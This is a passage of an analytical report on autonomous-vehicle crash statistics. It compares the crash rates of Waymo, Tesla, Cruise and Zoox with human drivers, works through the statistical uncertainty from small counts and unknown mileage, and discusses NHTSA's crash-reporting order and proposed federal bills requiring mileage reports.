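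The result depends on which crashes an analyst counts. Goodall used the ratio for severe and police-reportable crashes because it most closely matched Tesla's definition of a crash, one that triggered an airbag or another active restraint. For airbag crashes alone, the larger study had 29 per 100 million miles on freeways and 26 elsewhere, which would not reduce Tesla's 43%. But those rates come from only about nine crashes, too few to settle the question.

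The same adjustment would matter for robotaxis. Waymo's driverless cars stayed off freeways during the period that Teoh and colleagues studied. If a rival did half its driving on freeways and the twofold ratio applied, its crash rate would be about 25% lower than Waymo's even if both companies' cars drove equally well.

### The missing mileage

Teoh and colleagues could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because no other company had published usable driverless mileage. They had 41 possibly police-reportable driverless crashes for Cruise, but no mileage to divide them by. Cruise would have needed about 32 million driverless miles for its rate to match Waymo's, or 17 million to match human drivers in San Francisco. The federal files don't show whether it drove either distance.

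Lin and colleagues note a tension when outsiders depend on a company's own figures, because the company has the most complete records but also an interest in the result. A company can also publish a rate without the numbers used to calculate it. Tesla's quarterly reports gave the average miles between crashes but not the number of crashes or the total mileage, so nobody outside Tesla could calculate a confidence interval.

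Companies can also revise their rates after publishing them. Goodall (2024), in *A note on Tesla's revised safety report crash rates*, compared Tesla's figures before and after the company revised them in January 2023. Changes to quarterly Autopilot crash rates ranged from a 10.8% decrease to a 12.7% increase. Tesla said it had found double-counted events, crashes in which no restraint had deployed, and invalid or duplicated mileage records.

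The revision also merged two categories of driving without Autopilot, one with active safety features and one without. The combined rate should fall between the two old ones, but in 8 of 11 quarters it was higher than both. For the third quarter of 2019, the old rates were 37.0 and 54.9 crashes per 100 million miles, and the new combined rate was 64.1. Goodall thought Tesla had probably reclassified some crashes, but couldn't confirm this without the crash counts and mileage.

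If an outsider can only estimate a fleet's mileage, the interval for its crash rate has to be wider. Suppose a fleet has had 10 crashes in 5 to 10 million miles. The exact interval for the expected count is 4.80 to 18.4. Dividing the lower limit by 10 million miles and the upper limit by 5 million gives a range of 0.48 to 3.7 crashes per million miles. The highest plausible rate is 7.7 times the lowest, compared with 3.8 times if the mileage were known.

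That range combines the worst cases. If the error in the mileage is random and independent of the crashes, the two variances add:

Variance of ln(crash rate) ≈ 1/n + s²

Here n is the number of crashes and s is the relative standard error of the mileage. The next table lists factors calculated from this formula. Multiplying and dividing the measured rate by the factor gives the upper and lower ends of the approximate 95% interval.

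| Crashes | Mileage known exactly | Mileage with a 20% standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.86 | 2.08 |
| 100 | 1.22 | 1.55 |
| 1,000 | 1.06 | 1.49 |

If the fleet has had only 10 crashes, most of the uncertainty comes from the small count, and the uncertain mileage adds little. By 1,000 crashes, the mileage accounts for nearly all the uncertainty. The uncertainty factor can't fall below 1.48 without a better mileage figure, however many crashes the fleet has.

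## What do the records show about Waymo, Tesla, Cruise and Zoox?

Waymo's driverless cars have far fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers, and that is the only firm result in the public records. Tesla's robotaxis probably have more reported incidents per mile than Waymo's, but the gap is closer to twofold than to the fifteenfold that one comparison found. Cruise's cars probably also crashed more often than Waymo's, though the size of the difference is unknown. Zoox has too little data to rank it against the others.

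### Waymo and human drivers

By the end of 2024, Waymo's driverless cars had been in 64 police-reportable crashes over 49.96 million miles. Teoh and colleagues estimated that this rate was 0.32 times the human rate in the same areas and years, with a 95% interval of 0.25 to 0.40. Random error can't explain a difference that large, so any serious doubt has to be about how the researchers counted.

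Their main judgment was that 308 of Waymo's 372 driverless crashes were too minor for a reasonable person to report to the police. Waymo would match the human rate at 203 reportable crashes, so they would have to be wrong about 139 of those 308. The error is probably much smaller, since only 16% of the dismissed crashes across all companies showed some sign of police involvement in the reports. Adding 16% of Waymo's 308 would bring its total to 113 reportable crashes, or 0.56 times the human rate.

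The mix of cities matters even less. Los Angeles accounts for 41% of the human miles in the study but only 10% of Waymo's. If we weight each city's human rate by Waymo's mileage there, human drivers would have had 192 crashes instead of 203, and the ratio would be 0.33.

Among the three cities with more than a handful of crashes, Waymo's weakest result was in San Francisco, where its rate was 35% below the human rate, with an exact interval of 4% to 58% below. The human figure also covers Oakland and other surrounding areas where Waymo didn't drive. In Austin, Waymo once looked slightly worse than human drivers based on two crashes. It has since driven 21 million miles there and reports an injury crash rate 84% below its human benchmark.

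These results don't show how Waymo compares with other self-driving companies, because the study includes no crash rates for them.

We also can't compare Waymo's ratio with one that a rival has calculated for itself. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) describes a Cruise blog post that claimed 65% fewer collisions than human ride-hail drivers in San Francisco. That is a ratio of 0.35, almost the same as Waymo's 0.32. But a ratio doesn't show the benchmark behind it, and Cruise's human benchmark was one crash per 15,414 miles, or 65 per million, which is 16 times the human rate in the IIHS study.

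### Tesla's incident counts

Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin in late June 2025 with a safety monitor in each car, usually in the passenger seat. It began removing the monitors on January 22, 2026. Both before and since that date, outsiders have calculated Tesla's incident rate by dividing the number of incidents in NHTSA's files by whatever mileage figures they could find.

The earliest count in the table below comes from McDee (2025), in *New data reveals how often Tesla's Robotaxis hit trouble*. A post in the Motley Fool forum thread *Tesla Austin “robotaxi”* has a higher count for the same mileage. AGI Friday's *Tesla Robotaxis vs Human Drivers (and Waymos and Zooxes)*, a newsletter post, covers June 15 to December 15, 2025, and gives a low and a high mileage. Electrek, a news site about electric cars, took a third mileage for nine crashes from a chart in Tesla's earnings report.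 Grzelewski (2026), in *Elon Musk’s biggest bet hits a pothole*, reported the total to January 2026. Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, counted the driverless incidents separately. (FSD, or Full Self-Driving, is Tesla's Level 2 system for private cars.)

| Source and period | Incidents | Miles | Incidents per million miles | 95% interval, from the count alone |
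|---|---|---|---|---|
| McDee, to September 2025 | 4 | 250,000 | 16 | 4.4 to 41 |
| Forum post, 2025 | 7 | 250,000 | 28 | 11 to 58 |
| AGI Friday, to December 2025, low mileage | 9 | 135,562 | 66 | 30 to 126 |
| AGI Friday, to December 2025, high mileage | 9 | 456,099 | 20 | 9.0 to 37 |
| Electrek, to November 2025 | 9 | 500,000 | 18 | 8.2 to 34 |
| Grzelewski, to January 2026 | 14 | 800,000 | 17.5 | 9.6 to 29 |
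| Motorhead, driverless only, to September 2026 | 24 | 2 million | 12 | 7.7 to 17.9 |

The first two rows differ because reports arrive late. McDee listed one incident for September 2025, but AGI Friday later listed four for that month. Rates calculated from the newest month of data will therefore often be too low.

AGI Friday based its low mileage figure on the assumption that Tesla's published total included supervised rides in California, and so assigned most of the miles to that service. It later withdrew the assumption because a Tesla executive had put the California miles alone above a million by October 2025. The rate of 66 per million depended on the low mileage figure, so it is no longer supported either.

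A related web page, *Explanatory Note (AI-generated text)*, accounts for both the small count and the doubtful mileage by combining the worst cases of each. For the nine incidents and AGI Friday's two mileage figures, this gives a range of about 10 to 121 incidents per million miles. Using only the higher mileage, the range is 10 to 36.

Tesla's early mileage also covers only paid trips, while its incidents include any that happened in testing or between fares. Waymo's rider-only total includes miles driven with nobody in the car, which undercuts AGI Friday's argument that the comparison is fair because the problem affects all the companies alike. If a third of Tesla's driving was unpaid, its rate to January 2026 would be 11.7 incidents per million miles, not 17.5.

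### Are Tesla's robotaxis worse than human drivers?

Electrek calculated that Tesla's robotaxis crashed nine times as often as human drivers, assuming that humans have one police-reported crash per 500,000 miles. Adding an estimate of unreported crashes raised the human rate to one per 200,000 miles and lowered the ratio to about 3.6. Grzelewski compared Electrek's later estimate for the robotaxis with Tesla's figure for human drivers and got a similar result, "nearly four times". Fortune (2026) then attributed the fourfold gap to Tesla's published findings, although Tesla had supplied only the figure for human drivers.

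All these ratios include robotaxi incidents that few drivers would report to anyone. In four of the nine incidents on AGI Friday's list, the robotaxi was moving at 2 mph or less. In another, a car backing up in an intersection touched the robotaxi.

Teoh and colleagues judged 22% of self-driving crashes to be possibly police-reportable, which allows a rough correction. If that share applied to Tesla's 14 incidents, about three would qualify, or 3.8 per million miles, against 3.48 for human drivers in Austin. At Cruise's share of 35%, about five would qualify, or about 6 per million miles. Three crashes in 800,000 miles are compatible with any true rate from 0.8 to 11 per million, so the record to January 2026 can't show whether Tesla's cars were better or worse than human drivers. The cars also had monitors on board, who may have prevented other crashes.

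### What the narratives changed

Tesla at first asked NHTSA to redact the narrative of every crash. According to Torque News, all 18 of its reports contained the same line about confidential business information. The narratives became public in 2026, and Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reported that remote operators were driving during at least two of the crashes. In one, the operator drove the car up a curb and into a metal fence.

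Motorhead later found five such crashes, three of them after January 22, and none in more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox. If those three are among the 24 driverless incidents, removing them leaves 21, or 10.5 per million miles. That would be the right count for judging the software, but the remote drivers' mistakes should be included when judging the service passengers receive.

Loynds (2026), in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*, noted that every remote takeover in the crash reports ended in a collision. That would be true however good the remote drivers were, because a takeover that ends well doesn't produce a crash report. Four of the eight crashes in the headline involved Cybercabs (Tesla's purpose-built robotaxi) with a human supervising, and the other four can't be converted into a crash rate because there is no separate mileage figure for Cybercabs.

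### The "surge" of August and September 2026

Motorhead reported that Tesla's driverless crashes surged in August and September 2026. There were three a month from May to July, then nine in August and six in September. If Tesla had driven the same distance each month, 15 of the 24 crashes would be unlikely to fall in those two months by chance (two-sided p = 0.04).

But the fleet was growing very fast. Tesla had announced 380,000 unsupervised miles in July and, as Dow reported, 1 million by September 3. The total was close to 2 million miles (3.2 million kilometers) by the end of September, according to *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华”* (苏, 2026), a Tencent News article on Tesla's quarterly results. Assuming that miles accumulated at a steady rate between these dates gives a rough mileage for each period.

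| Period in 2026 | Incidents | Estimated miles | Incidents per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 22 to July 31 | 9 | 0.5 million | 18 |
| August | 9 | 0.45 million | 20 |
| September | 6 | 1.05 million | 6 |

Motorhead's claim that crashes rose faster than miles doesn't fit the published mileage. August and September account for about 75% of the miles, so at a constant rate they would have had 18 of the 24 incidents, but they had 15. The rate fell from about 18 incidents per million miles to 10, although a drop this large could easily be chance (two-sided p = 0.24).

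Late reports could still raise the September count, as they did a year earlier. But Tesla would have to report 12 more incidents for August and September to match the earlier rate.

The crash rate was also lower without monitors (12 per million miles) than with them (17.5), but this doesn't show that the cars improved or that the monitors didn't help. The exact confidence interval for the ratio of the monitored rate to the driverless rate runs from 0.7 to 2.9, which includes 1, or no difference. The earlier mileage also leaves out unpaid driving.

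### Two ratios between Tesla and Waymo

McDee's comparison of Tesla with Waymo in 2025 and the one in the forum post use nearly the same Waymo mileage, but their results differ almost tenfold.

| | Tesla | Waymo | Tesla's rate ÷ Waymo's | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McDee | 4 in 250,000 miles | 1,267 in 125 million miles | 1.6 | 0.4 to 4.1 |
| Forum post | 7 in 250,000 miles | 234 in 128 million miles | 15 | 6.1 to 32 |

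(The forum post gives a narrower interval, 8.9 to 23.8, which understates the uncertainty of a count of seven.)

Tesla's higher count accounts for a factor of 1.75. The remaining factor of 5.5 comes from the Waymo counts, neither of which matches its mileage.

McDee's count of 1,267 crashes is described as Waymo's overall total, so it probably includes crashes with a safety driver on board, which make up 24% of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS data. The 125 million miles are driverless only, so dividing the crashes by those miles would make Waymo's crash rate look higher than it is.

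The forum post has the opposite error. Its count of 234 crashes can't be Waymo's total for 128 million miles, because Waymo's driverless cars had already had 372 crashes in their first 50 million. The post most likely counts only the crashes in NHTSA's current data file. NHTSA started that file when the reporting rules changed on June 16, 2025, and moved older reports to an archive. The post's count of seven Tesla incidents is consistent with this, because AGI Friday's list also has seven up to the end of September.

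If so, the 234 crashes happened over about three and a half months of driving. Waymo had driven 170.7 million driverless miles by the end of 2025, up from 50 million a year earlier, an average of about 10 million a month. At that pace, it would have driven around 35 million miles in the period. Waymo's rate would then be 6.7 crashes per million miles, and Tesla's would be 4.2 times as high, with an interval of 1.7 to 8.8.

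The counts from Torque News allow a rough check. Tesla had 18 reports and Waymo had 697. Waymo's count must also come from the current file, because its all-time total was already far higher. The two rates would be equal if Waymo had driven about 39 times as far as Tesla. By mid-January 2026, it had driven closer to 90 times as far since the file began, which suggests that Tesla had a little over twice as many reports per mile.

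The gap is smaller for Tesla's driverless record. Its 12 incidents per million miles are 1.8 times the estimated 6.7 for Waymo, or 1.6 times the 7.4 that follows from the 372 crashes in the IIHS study. Because the Tesla count is small, the ratio could be anywhere from 1.0 to 2.7. Tesla's rate of all reported incidents is therefore probably higher than Waymo's, provided that the two companies report the same kinds of event. Waymo says that in 41% of its reported collisions, both vehicles' speeds changed by less than 1 mph. Tesla publishes no similar figure, so nobody can check whether its incidents are as minor.

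### Too few injuries to rank

Reported injuries would make a better comparison than all incidents, because companies have less room to differ over what to report. But Motorhead mentions only one injury crash among Tesla's 24 driverless incidents, in September 2026.

Even that one is open to question. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* summarizes a Tesla report from Dallas in the same month, which may describe the same event. The car drove over a pothole at about 29 mph, and one of the two riders later reported having sought medical care. NHTSA's file lists this as a minor injury with hospitalization. Teoh and colleagues excluded incidents in which a car only ran over small debris, and they might have excluded a pothole strike too. Reports also change after publication. An update to one of Tesla's July 2025 incidents added an injury with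 hospitalization, which raised AGI Friday's injury count from one to two.

At Waymo's rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, a fleet would average 1.3 in 2 million miles. If Tesla had one injury crash over that distance, its true rate could be anywhere from 0.02 to 4.2 times Waymo's, which is too wide a range to tell which fleet is safer.

The injury record leans against the claim in Motorhead's title that the robotaxis have become less safe than humans. Over 2 million miles in Austin, human drivers would have about 2.9 police-reported injury crashes at the IIHS study's rate, or 6.5 at Waymo's benchmark, which adds an allowance for unreported injuries. The robotaxis' one injury crash is below both figures, but clearly below only the second.

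Tesla would need about 12 million driverless miles for an 80% chance of detecting an injury rate twice Waymo's. Tesla may reach that total soon. *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (Lambert, 2026) reported that in October Waymo was driving seven times as many miles a week as Tesla's robotaxis. If Waymo was driving as much as it had in the spring, that ratio implies about 550,000 miles a week for Tesla, or 10 million in a little over four months.

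### Cruise in San Francisco

Cruise and Waymo both ran driverless cars in San Francisco, so their crashes can be compared within one city. Teoh and colleagues counted 32 police-reportable driverless crashes there for Cruise and 25 for Waymo. But Cruise stopped driving in October 2023, and 19 of Waymo's 25 crashes happened in 2024, so the two counts largely cover different periods.

Waymo's crash rate in San Francisco in 2023 was 2.44 per million miles, based on six crashes. Cruise would have needed to drive about 13 million miles in the city to match that rate, but Chen and Shladover found that it had driven far fewer. They combined crash reports with the mileage that companies must report to California's Public Utilities Commission, which licenses passenger services.

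| Driving in San Francisco | Crashes | Miles | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, driverless, September 2022 to August 2023 | 14 | 994,842 | 14.1 |
| Cruise, driverless, unpaid rides, March 2022 to August 2023 | 27 | 461,045 | 58.6 |
| Cruise, driverless, paid rides, June 2022 to August 2023 | 17 | 266,021 | 63.9 |
| Uber drivers, 2020 | 2,158 | 139 million | 15.5 |

These rates include crashes of any severity, so they are much higher than the rates for police-reportable crashes. Cruise's two services combined had 4.3 times Waymo's rate, with an exact interval of 2.3 to 8.5. Chen and Shladover considered the driverless samples too small for conclusions about safety. That is right for injury crashes, since Cruise had two and Waymo had none. But it is too cautious for crashes of all kinds, because two equally safe fleets would produce a split this uneven less than once in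 100,000 tries.

Possible errors in the mileage are a bigger concern than chance. Chen and Shladover calculated the crashes on unpaid rides by subtracting those on paid rides from all of Cruise's driverless crashes in the city. If Cruise also drove miles that it didn't have to report to the commission, the count includes the crashes from those miles but the mileage total leaves the miles out. Cruise may have driven such miles, because its blog post covered its first million miles, apparently driverless ones, while the commission's figures add up to only 727,066. With a million miles, the ratio to Waymo would be 3.1. Cruise would need about 3.1 million miles for the two companies' rates to be equal.

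Cruise's cars did worse or slightly better than human drivers, depending on which drivers they are compared with. Their crash rate was about four times that of the Uber drivers, who may not have reported every crash. It was slightly below the 65 crashes per million miles in Cruise's own benchmark, but Chen and Shladover suspected that this figure counted some crashes twice.

The data on fault don't show a reliable difference between the companies either. Teoh and colleagues judged the Cruise car to be the likely or possible primary contributor in 9 of its 41 police-reportable driverless crashes (22%), and the Waymo car in 10 of 64 (16%). The exact confidence intervals are 11% to 38% for Cruise and 8% to 27% for Waymo, and a difference this large would arise by chance about 40% of the time. Confirming it would take roughly 600 crashes from each company. Each company also had two crashes with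 serious injuries.

Cruise's service ended because of one crash, in October 2023. Its car dragged a pedestrian and, according to Teoh and colleagues, probably made the person's injuries worse. In 2024 NHTSA announced a consent order with Cruise because the company had failed to report the crash fully.

As with Uber's fatal crash, the car's behavior is better evidence than any rate based on one event. Cruise's incomplete report also casts doubt on the other figures in this section, because outsiders count Cruise's crashes from reports that Cruise wrote.

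### Zoox's ten crashes

Zoox had ten possibly police-reportable crashes through 2024, none of them in driverless operation. Teoh and colleagues thought the Zoox car was the primary contributor to one of the ten. With so few crashes, the true share in which the Zoox car is the primary contributor could be anywhere from under 1% to 45%.

Whether Zoox crashed more or less often than human drivers depends on its mileage, which is missing. If it drove 1 million miles in that period, the exact confidence interval for its rate starts at 4.8 police-reportable crashes per million miles, above the human rate of 4.06 in the IIHS study. If it drove 10 million, the interval ends at 1.8, less than half the human rate.

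California's Department of Motor Vehicles publishes each company's test mileage, so an analyst could calculate a supervised crash rate for Zoox in that state. That rate would exclude the Las Vegas service and any of the ten crashes that happened outside California. Even with exact mileage for all ten, Zoox's measured rate would have to be about twice or half Waymo's for the difference to be statistically significant.

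## Why have regulators and researchers declined to rank companies?

NHTSA doesn't rank self-driving companies by safety, and it has twice explained that its crash files aren't meant for that. The agency's objection is that the files don't include mileage, while statisticians say most fleets have had too few crashes to compare. NHTSA doesn't need a ranking for its main job, which is to find defects, because a single crash can reveal one. Critics answer that the agency could require companies to report mileage, and two bills in Congress would make them do so.

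### What NHTSA said in 2022 and 2026

When NHTSA released its first crash data in June 2022, it warned that the data "cannot be used to compare the safety of manufacturers against one another". The agency explained that it had not adjusted the counts for the number of vehicles or the miles they traveled.

In May 2026, NHTSA gave a different kind of reason, saying that the Standing General Order was an early-warning mechanism for safety defects and was not currently designed to support "apples-to-apples" scorecards. It argued that adding mileage data "would alter the focus and burdens of the reporting requirements".

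The 2022 statement is about the limits of the data, and it would be much weaker if companies had to report mileage. The 2026 statement reflects NHTSA's policy choice about what the order should do, and the word "currently" allows for a different choice later.

Neither statement mentions small counts, but the 2022 data would have been unfit for a ranking even with exact mileage. Twenty-five companies had reported 130 ADS crashes, an average of about five each. With five crashes and known mileage, the upper end of the exact 95% interval for the crash rate is about seven times the lower end.

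NHTSA does rate new car models for buyers through its five-star program, but it bases the ratings on crash tests run under the same conditions for every model. The ratings therefore don't depend on how many miles a model has been driven or how many crashes it has had on the road.

### Finding a defect takes no crash rate

Federal law requires manufacturers to recall vehicles or equipment with a defect that poses an unreasonable risk to safety. The law treats an automated driving system as equipment, so faulty driving software can lead to a recall.

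A crash report contains only enough information for NHTSA to decide whether to look further. The agency also reads police reports, news stories and consumer complaints. If a crash looks worrying, NHTSA can demand more data from the company and open an investigation. Companies must separately tell the agency about any safety defect they find.

Suppose a robotaxi drives past a row of cones into a closed lane and hits a parked digger. One such crash in a million miles gives a very imprecise estimate of the rate, with an exact 95% confidence interval of 0.03 to 5.6 crashes per million miles. But investigators can use the car's recordings to find out why it ignored the cones. If the cause is in the software, every car running the same version probably has the same fault. NHTSA can then seek a recall without knowing how the company's crash rate compares with other companies' rates.

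In a similar case, Waymo recalled thousands of vehicles and suspended freeway driving after its cars drove through construction zones at speed, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). Its cars had also repeatedly failed to slow or stop for school buses. Yet Waymo is the one company with firm evidence of a crash rate well below that of human drivers. A ranking by crash rate could therefore have put Waymo first while its cars still had a serious defect.

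Some dangerous behavior rarely causes a crash. In July 2026, NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, told self-driving companies to fix a "clear pattern" of interference with emergency vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026). A robotaxi that blocks an ambulance may not hit anything, and so may never appear in crash records. NHTSA could still act, and it planned to meet the developers within weeks.

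This approach works less well when the risk is spread over many ordinary crashes. Suppose one fleet brakes too abruptly, and other drivers rear-end its cars twice as often as a rival's. Each report would describe a human driver hitting a robotaxi from behind, and none would look like a software defect, so only the crash rate would reveal the pattern. NHTSA acknowledges that an automated car can contribute to a crash even when another vehicle hits it, but since June 2025 companies have not had to report most minor crashes of this kind.

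### What commenters asked for

NHTSA must periodically ask the public and the White House budget office whether it may keep collecting the reports. Its request in March 2026 drew fourteen comments, four of them from the same person. Most commenters supported another three years of reporting but wanted changes.

IIHS made the clearest request for exposure data, asking NHTSA to require every company to report its whole fleet's mileage each month, by location and in a standard form. It also wanted one up-to-date record per crash and a code for the level of automation in use just before impact. IIHS said good data would let a researcher download the latest file, run a program and get usable results, which it called impossible with the current files.

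IIHS argued that better crash and mileage data would help researchers and also help NHTSA find defects. It suggested limiting the extra work by requiring companies to report only the kinds of crash that human drivers report to the police, which would mean far fewer reports. A shorter form could cover the minor crashes that still interest defect investigators.

Consumer Reports (2026), the nonprofit that tests and rates products, supported the extension but did not ask for mileage. It wanted NHTSA to restrict redactions of crash narratives and to require any company technically able to monitor its vehicles to identify and report their crashes. Under the current rule, a company has to report a crash only after it receives notice of it. Consumer Reports gave the example of Ford, which learned of a fatal crash in San Antonio involving BlueCruise, its Level 2 system, from a social media post two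 weeks later. Ford collected data from its cars to evaluate the system, but had not designed that collection to transmit crash information. The broader requirement would make crash counts more comparable, because a company could no longer lower its count by choosing not to monitor its vehicles for crashes.

Texas, where both Waymo and Tesla run robotaxis, didn't ask for mileage either. Its transportation department (TxDOT, 2026) supported the extension but thought NHTSA's estimate of two hours per report might be too low for small companies. It suggested tiered reporting based on severity, with priority for incidents that hold up emergency services, public transit or traffic. It also questioned whether a company should be able to keep secret that its car was outside its operational design domain.

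The car industry's main trade group opposed the order in its current form. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), whose members include developers of self-driving cars, argued that the data don't meet the standards needed for "valid statistical comparison". One of its reasons was the lack of adjustment for vehicles or miles. But the changes it recommended did not include mileage reports. It wanted NHTSA to:

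- drop Level 2 systems from the order
- stop requiring reports of ADS crashes with less than $1,000 of damage
- count a system as engaged only if it was on within five seconds of the crash, as under European rules, instead of 30.

The five-second window would remove some crashes that happen just after a safety monitor takes over. The alliance said it would support a national data repository if the law also barred states and cities from requiring their own reports.

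NHTSA kept the order unchanged. It considered the 30-second window still appropriate and noted that changing it would make new reports harder to compare with old ones. Some commenters had asked for independent checks of companies' reports, but the agency replied that these would delay important information and add work. It did agree to consider presenting the data in ways that would help the public review them.

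### Can NHTSA cite mileage it declines to collect?

NHTSA's position is somewhat circular. Its files can't support comparisons because they lack mileage, and they lack mileage partly because the agency doesn't intend them for comparisons. That is consistent for an agency that only wants to find defects. But the missing mileage isn't an independent reason that companies can't be compared, because NHTSA could collect it.

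The burden of collecting mileage from robotaxi companies looks modest. NHTSA expects 67 companies to report ADS crashes and allows two hours for each report. If a monthly mileage report also took two hours, the total would be:

67 companies × 12 months × 2 hours = 1,608 hours a year

The mileage reports would add about 8% to the 19,208 hours that NHTSA estimates for the whole order. The agency expects companies to spend about 5,200 hours a year on monthly reports of less serious ADS crashes. Halving that time, along the lines IIHS suggested, would save more hours than the mileage reports would add. Breaking down mileage by county or software version might take longer to set up, but robotaxi operators already track their vehicles closely.

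The burden argument is stronger for Level 2 systems. Those cars belong to private owners, there are millions of them, and some don't send their makers the necessary data. NHTSA could avoid this problem by requiring mileage only for ADS vehicles, just as it already requires several kinds of crash report only for them.

NHTSA says it can obtain a company's mileage when it investigates that company. That works for judging how often a known fault occurs, but outsiders need every company's mileage for the same period under the same definition. If NHTSA asks for mileage only after a run of crashes, it will also tend to calculate rates when bad luck has made them highest, as people did after Uber's fatal crash. Regular reports would provide the mileage before anyone knew which company would have the next cluster of crashes.

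Mileage data would also make the order a better early-warning tool. NHTSA now expects reports of about 5,400 ADS crashes a year, around 35 times the pace of the order's first ten months. Fleets have grown so much that a rise was inevitable, but the agency can't tell from the reports alone how much of an increase comes from extra driving and how much from cars crashing more often per mile. The same uncertainty applied to Tesla's apparent surge in August 2026.

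On balance, the case for requiring robotaxi companies to report mileage is stronger than NHTSA's case against it. Official monthly mileage would not make small crash counts any larger, but it would make it easier to avoid mismatches like those in the 2025 comparisons of Tesla with Waymo. It is reasonable to worry that official mileage would encourage more scorecards based on two or three crashes and make them look more authoritative, but people already publish such scorecards with worse data.

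### Two bills that would require mileage

Members of Congress have proposed two ways to collect the missing figures. One is the *AV Safety Data Act*, which Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts introduced in January 2026. It would keep the current crash reports and add a monthly report of miles, injuries and "unplanned stoppages", such as a robotaxi stuck in a traffic lane. NHTSA would have to publish the data in machine-readable form and could not reduce the requirements for ten years.

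The *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026*, a much broader House bill from Representative Bob Latta of Ohio, would require each manufacturer to prepare a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that its system doesn't pose an unreasonable risk. The January draft would also replace the Standing General Order with a national repository of serious crashes and require mileage reports for at least five years, according to the law firm Sidley's summary, *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles*. PolicyRisk, a site that tracks legislation, lists the same repository and mileage reports in the version Latta introduced in February.

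The table compares these proposals with what IIHS requested.

| Proposal | Frequency | Miles to report | Breakdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| IIHS comment | Monthly | The whole fleet's | Location |
| AV Safety Data Act | Monthly | All miles on public roads by ADS vehicles; miles with the system engaged for Level 2 | Make, model, model year, software version, freeway or not, state and county, occupied or not |
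| SELF DRIVE Act (January draft) | Quarterly | Miles with the ADS engaged | Sidley mentions only a total |

Representative Kevin Mullin of California introduced a House version of the AV Safety Data Act in July 2025. His office argues in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety Data Act* that data collected under the bill would help compare safety rates across manufacturers. The detailed breakdown would let analysts adjust for freeway driving, cities and empty cars, which they can't do now for most fleets.

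Even so, the bill has two gaps. Companies would report whether anyone was in the car but not whether that person was a safety monitor, so supervised test drives and driverless trips with passengers would apparently both count as occupied. The bill also doesn't limit ADS mileage to miles driven with the system engaged, but the crash reports cover only crashes in which the system was on at or shortly before impact. If a company's cars drove 1 million miles on software and another 1 million under manual control, dividing the crashes by all 2 million miles would halve the software's apparent crash rate.

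The SELF DRIVE Act avoids the problem of manual driving by counting only miles driven with the system engaged. But a single quarterly total would combine supervised miles with driverless ones, and freeway miles with city miles. Crash counts would also be much smaller because the repository focuses on serious crashes.

Neither bill has become law. According to Congress.wiki, Senator Markey's bill had not advanced since its introduction as of June 2026. His office (2026) listed the Transport Workers Union and Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety among the bill's supporters.

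The SELF DRIVE Act got a little further. A House subcommittee approved it in February, with support from an industry group that represents Waymo and opposition from unions, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026). In August, PolicySoup's *H.R. 7390 (119th) Passage Likelihood* still listed it as in committee.

The SELF DRIVE Act is disputed mainly because it would override many state and local restrictions on self-driving cars. Brooks (2026), testifying for the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, expressed "grave concerns" about what he called a "broad and unnecessary assertion of federal authority". A mileage requirement in such a bill could therefore fail for unrelated reasons.

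Supporters could have added either proposal to the large transportation bill Congress has been working on in 2026, but so far the drafts leave mileage out. In May, the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *E&C Advances 16 Bills to Full House* (2026) announced a 48–1 vote for the Motor Vehicle Modernization Act, which is meant to supply that bill's vehicle safety part. The SELF DRIVE Act was not among the 16 bills. *Summary of Surface Transportation Reauthorization Legislation* (2026), from the transportation technology association ITS America, lists no mileage reports for robotaxis in any of the House bills. It does list crash reports for driverless trucks, but those should follow the current order, which doesn't require mileage.

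The larger bill has also moved slowly. In July, *Graves* (Ogozalek, 2026) reported that it would not reach the House floor until after the August recess, although Congress faced a September 30 deadline. Petitioners were still urging Democrats to abandon it in mid-November (Wilson, 2026, *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill*).

### NHTSA's planned rules and California's mileage data

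NHTSA can collect mileage data without a new law. It plans to turn the Standing General Order into a permanent regulation (RIN 2127-AM63), and the public will be able to comment on the scope of the reports when the agency publishes a proposal. Mondaq's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements for Automated Driving* described an earlier announcement that the proposal would appear in November, before the order was then due to expire in April 2026, but NHTSA was still planning the rule in May 2026.

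A separate rule, RIN 2127-AM99, would cover the performance of self-driving cars. Its entry in the federal regulatory agenda describes tests of "behavioral competencies", meaning things a self-driving car must be able to do, and measures "to predict and to track safety outcomes" for each competency. The first step, a request for public comment, was scheduled for October 2026. Morrison told Bloomberg that officials hoped to finish the requirements before President Trump's term ends.

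Tests of this kind would judge each company against a standard instead of against its rivals. For example, a car would pass or fail a test for stopping at a school bus no matter how few miles its fleet had driven. Morrison wanted a manufacturer to be able to "know with certainty" whether its vehicle complies. That certainty isn't possible with a crash rate based on five crashes. Tracking safety outcomes on the road will still require some measure of exposure, so this rule could lead NHTSA to consider mileage again.

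California's Department of Motor Vehicles and Public Utilities Commission already collect mileage from competing companies, and the commission's figures allowed a comparison of Cruise and Waymo in San Francisco. But those figures apparently left out some of Cruise's driving, so the mileage regulators collect may not cover the same driving as the crash counts.

Federal action could also reduce what states collect. NHTSA wants to replace what it calls an "onerous patchwork" of state laws, and the SELF DRIVE draft would stop states from requiring crash reports that the national repository already covers. The alliance's version would bar separate state reporting altogether. If Congress adopted that ban without requiring detailed mileage nationally, analysts could lose California's figures without an equally useful replacement.

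### How researchers limit their claims

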